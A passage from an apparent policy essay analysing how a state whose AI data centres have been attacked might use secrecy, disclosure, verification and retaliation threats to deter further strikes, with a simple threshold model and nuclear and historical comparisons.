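| Hide everything | The project may be recovering in secret and nearing a breakthrough | Spy more intensively, and attack any important site it finds |
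| Hide locations but display surviving retaliation | Another open attack would be costly and might miss | Avoid open attacks and try sabotage it can deny |
| Disclose the setback | The project has lost time, unless the announcement is a trick | Look for confirmation, and wait if it finds some |
| Offer limited verification | The known sites are not training a dangerous model, but a hidden one might be | Wait for further reports and ask for wider access |

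If the attacked state hides everything, its rival has to guess at all four quantities that the state might influence. Secrecy may lower *r*, because the rival cannot find the surviving computers, but it doesn't convince the rival that *c* is high or *d* is low. For a state with an unfinished project, the lower *r* helps only a little. If secrecy reduced *r* from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from −4.5 to −1.5, which is still below zero. Mueller also notes that some attacks on AI projects have very little downside for the attacker, so they may be worth attempting even if concealment means they will probably fail.

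A state that hides locations but displays its means of retaliation depends less on what the rival imagines. It might test missiles, show that its military commands still work or remind the rival of its power over a trade route. These threats lower *a* whether or not any AI survived. If the rival would otherwise neither gain nor lose from attacking an unfinished project (*a* = 0), a credible threat to inflict losses of 6 would lower *a* to −6, below the threshold of −4.5, and prevent the attack.

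The retaliation has to hurt the attacker outside its AI industry because, as Mueller points out, a state losing the AI race might sacrifice its own projects to cripple the leader's. He also warns that threats of punishment work poorly against an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. A rival deterred from bombing might therefore poison training data or recruit an insider instead. The attacked state could reduce this danger by getting better at tracing sabotage, which Mueller considers a clear benefit because it does not threaten anyone who refrains from sabotage.

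Disclosing the setback could reassure a rival that feared an imminent breakthrough. If a convincing account of the losses lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold for an unfinished project would rise from −4.5 to −1.8, and a rival with an *a* of −3 would no longer attack. The same disclosure would harm a state that relied on fear of a usable system. Its threshold would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, and a rival with an *a* of 3 would now attack.

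The rival might suspect the state of feigning weakness, so losses that are hard to fake, such as cancelled services or customers moving elsewhere, would be more convincing. The state would also have to avoid publishing a full damage report, because that would help its attacker, much as a survey of Iran's bombed plants would help those who bombed them. AWS's September statement revealed much less than a full report would.

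Limited verification could make such an account believable. Sarah Kreps suggests that outsiders could track computing power, audit hardware and measure energy use without intrusive inspections. For example, a neutral team might confirm that the damaged site was drawing too little electricity to train a large model. Measuring electricity would not expose any code, but it also could not show what a working site was using the power for.

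More detailed inspections could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same volume. Civilian and military AI are so similar, and so many organisations use both, that inspectors would need to look closely at how a system worked to tell which it was. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. This might help inspectors find a weapon, but it would help less with a general-purpose model that its owner could use for civilian or military purposes.

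Verification can make an attacked state less safe if it reveals targets without reducing suspicion enough. In the earlier example of the unfinished project, the threshold was −4.5 before inspections. If inspectors lower *p* to 0.1 but reveal enough to raise *r* to 0.8, the threshold improves to −1.5. If they reveal just as much but lower *p* only to 0.4, it falls to −6. With *r* at 0.8, inspections help only if they bring *p* below 0.3. A state offering access would therefore want to disclose facts that settle a serious fear but are of little use for aiming weapons.

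Some of these responses combine better than others. Mueller observes that a state cannot fully protect its projects while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Backup copies and spare equipment create less of a conflict, since they help a project survive without giving it a new way to attack. The state could keep the locations of its backups secret, display its ordinary military forces and let outsiders measure electricity use at its largest sites, which satellites can already see. This would reveal few new targets, but it would not satisfy a rival that believed a smaller hidden site could finish the project.

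### Copying, theft and selective disclosure

Unlike uranium, a model can be copied. Copies help an attacked state recover, but a rival whose spies copied the model's weights could test what it can do, and the owner might not know about the theft. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. A state may therefore believe its capabilities are ambiguous when its rival knows them well.

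Theft might also give the rival less reason to attack. Mueller thinks China might let American companies make the discoveries, copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case, bombing the companies would destroy work China hoped to copy. A rival that expects to catch up quickly has a lower *d* in the attack rule. The nuclear cases have no close equivalent, although designs and scientists can also help a second country build a bomb.

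Software is harder to use as a deterrent once the owner has shown it. A missile still works after an enemy has watched a test, but a cyberattack often depends on a flaw that the enemy can repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), describes the resulting dilemma. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, an enemy may not believe a mere claim to have one, and a demonstration may show the enemy how to defeat it. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this to Moscow, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

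Green and Long suggest that revealing a secret capability is safer if its owner has other ways to get the same result and if the enemy would be slow to respond. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to expose Moscow's false account. It had other ways to listen, and replacing the Soviet communications system would have been expensive. By contrast, the United States reportedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an electronic-warfare programme aimed at Soviet command systems, because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

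In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long found that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they can duplicate it and doubt that the enemy can counter it. An AI system that could quickly find new software flaws might meet the first condition, since its owner could reveal one flaw and keep the rest secret. It is less clear that it would meet the second. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI good enough to transform cyberattacks should also transform defence, by helping the other side find and fix its weaknesses.

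A state might instead show what a weapon can do but conceal how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about the technology. An attacked AI power could try something similar by briefly disabling a noncritical system inside the rival's network. The rival would learn that some capability had survived, though it could not be sure that a much larger attack would succeed. It would also search for the security flaw, and it might mistake the demonstration for the start of a war.

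Weakness may push a government to take that risk. Jensen writes in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state that had just lost much of its AI computing could have all three reasons. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, treats the choice of what to reveal, and when, as a normal part of long-term military competition, and includes stealth aircraft among his examples. Both assume that the government controls what its rival learns, but a government that depends on private AI companies often does not.

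### Companies, customers and nuclear weapons

Iran's government can decide what to say about its uranium because it owns the uranium and the sites. Private companies own most American AI data centres, and after an attack their customers, investors and staff would need to know what had happened. A company might have to explain an interrupted service long before the government had settled on a policy. The government might also want its rival to believe that everything had survived, while the company was telling customers to move their data.

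China directs its AI industry more centrally and could probably impose silence more easily. But Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which outsiders can download and test. If those releases suddenly stopped after an attack, it might suggest either serious damage or a secret advance. Companies can still conceal much, including the strength of unreleased models, and they do not always answer an attacker's claims, as Amazon's silence in July showed. But their ordinary business makes complete secrecy harder to maintain than it has been for Iran.

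Unlike Iraq and Iran, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that AI will not let either country safely destroy the other's nuclear forces, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them. The attacker could never fully test its plan beforehand. If he is right, a lead in AI would give a state much less power over a nuclear-armed rival than many people fear, and *d* would be lower than in the more pessimistic examples above. But the rival's leaders would have to believe this, and they might not want to stake their country's survival on it.

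The risk of nuclear war also lowers the attacker's gain from an open strike. Suppose the attacker would lose 1,000 in such a war, and bombing a rival's main sites has a 5% chance of starting one. Its expected loss is 50, so if nothing else affected its gain, *a* would be −50, far below the −4.5 threshold for an unfinished project. The attacked state would gain almost nothing by adding doubt about its AI.

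Few people, however, would expect a nuclear response to covert sabotage such as corrupting a training run. If the chance of nuclear war were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be 1. Even if sabotage removed just 30% of the danger, the threshold would be −2.5 and the rival would go ahead. Mueller expects the risk of nuclear retaliation to be very small below some level of attack, though neither side may know exactly where that level lies. A nuclear-armed AI power would therefore mainly need protection against sabotage, and doubt about its capabilities would do little to deter a saboteur who expected to remain unidentified.

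Countries that host foreign-owned data centres are more exposed. Bahrain and the UAE have no nuclear weapons, and the companies that own the computers may answer to a different government. Iran could attack American-owned facilities there without striking the United States. A host country could not credibly hint at a hidden AI weapon that belonged to someone else. It would have to rely on air defences, stronger buildings and allies, while the data centres' customers would need copies kept in other countries.
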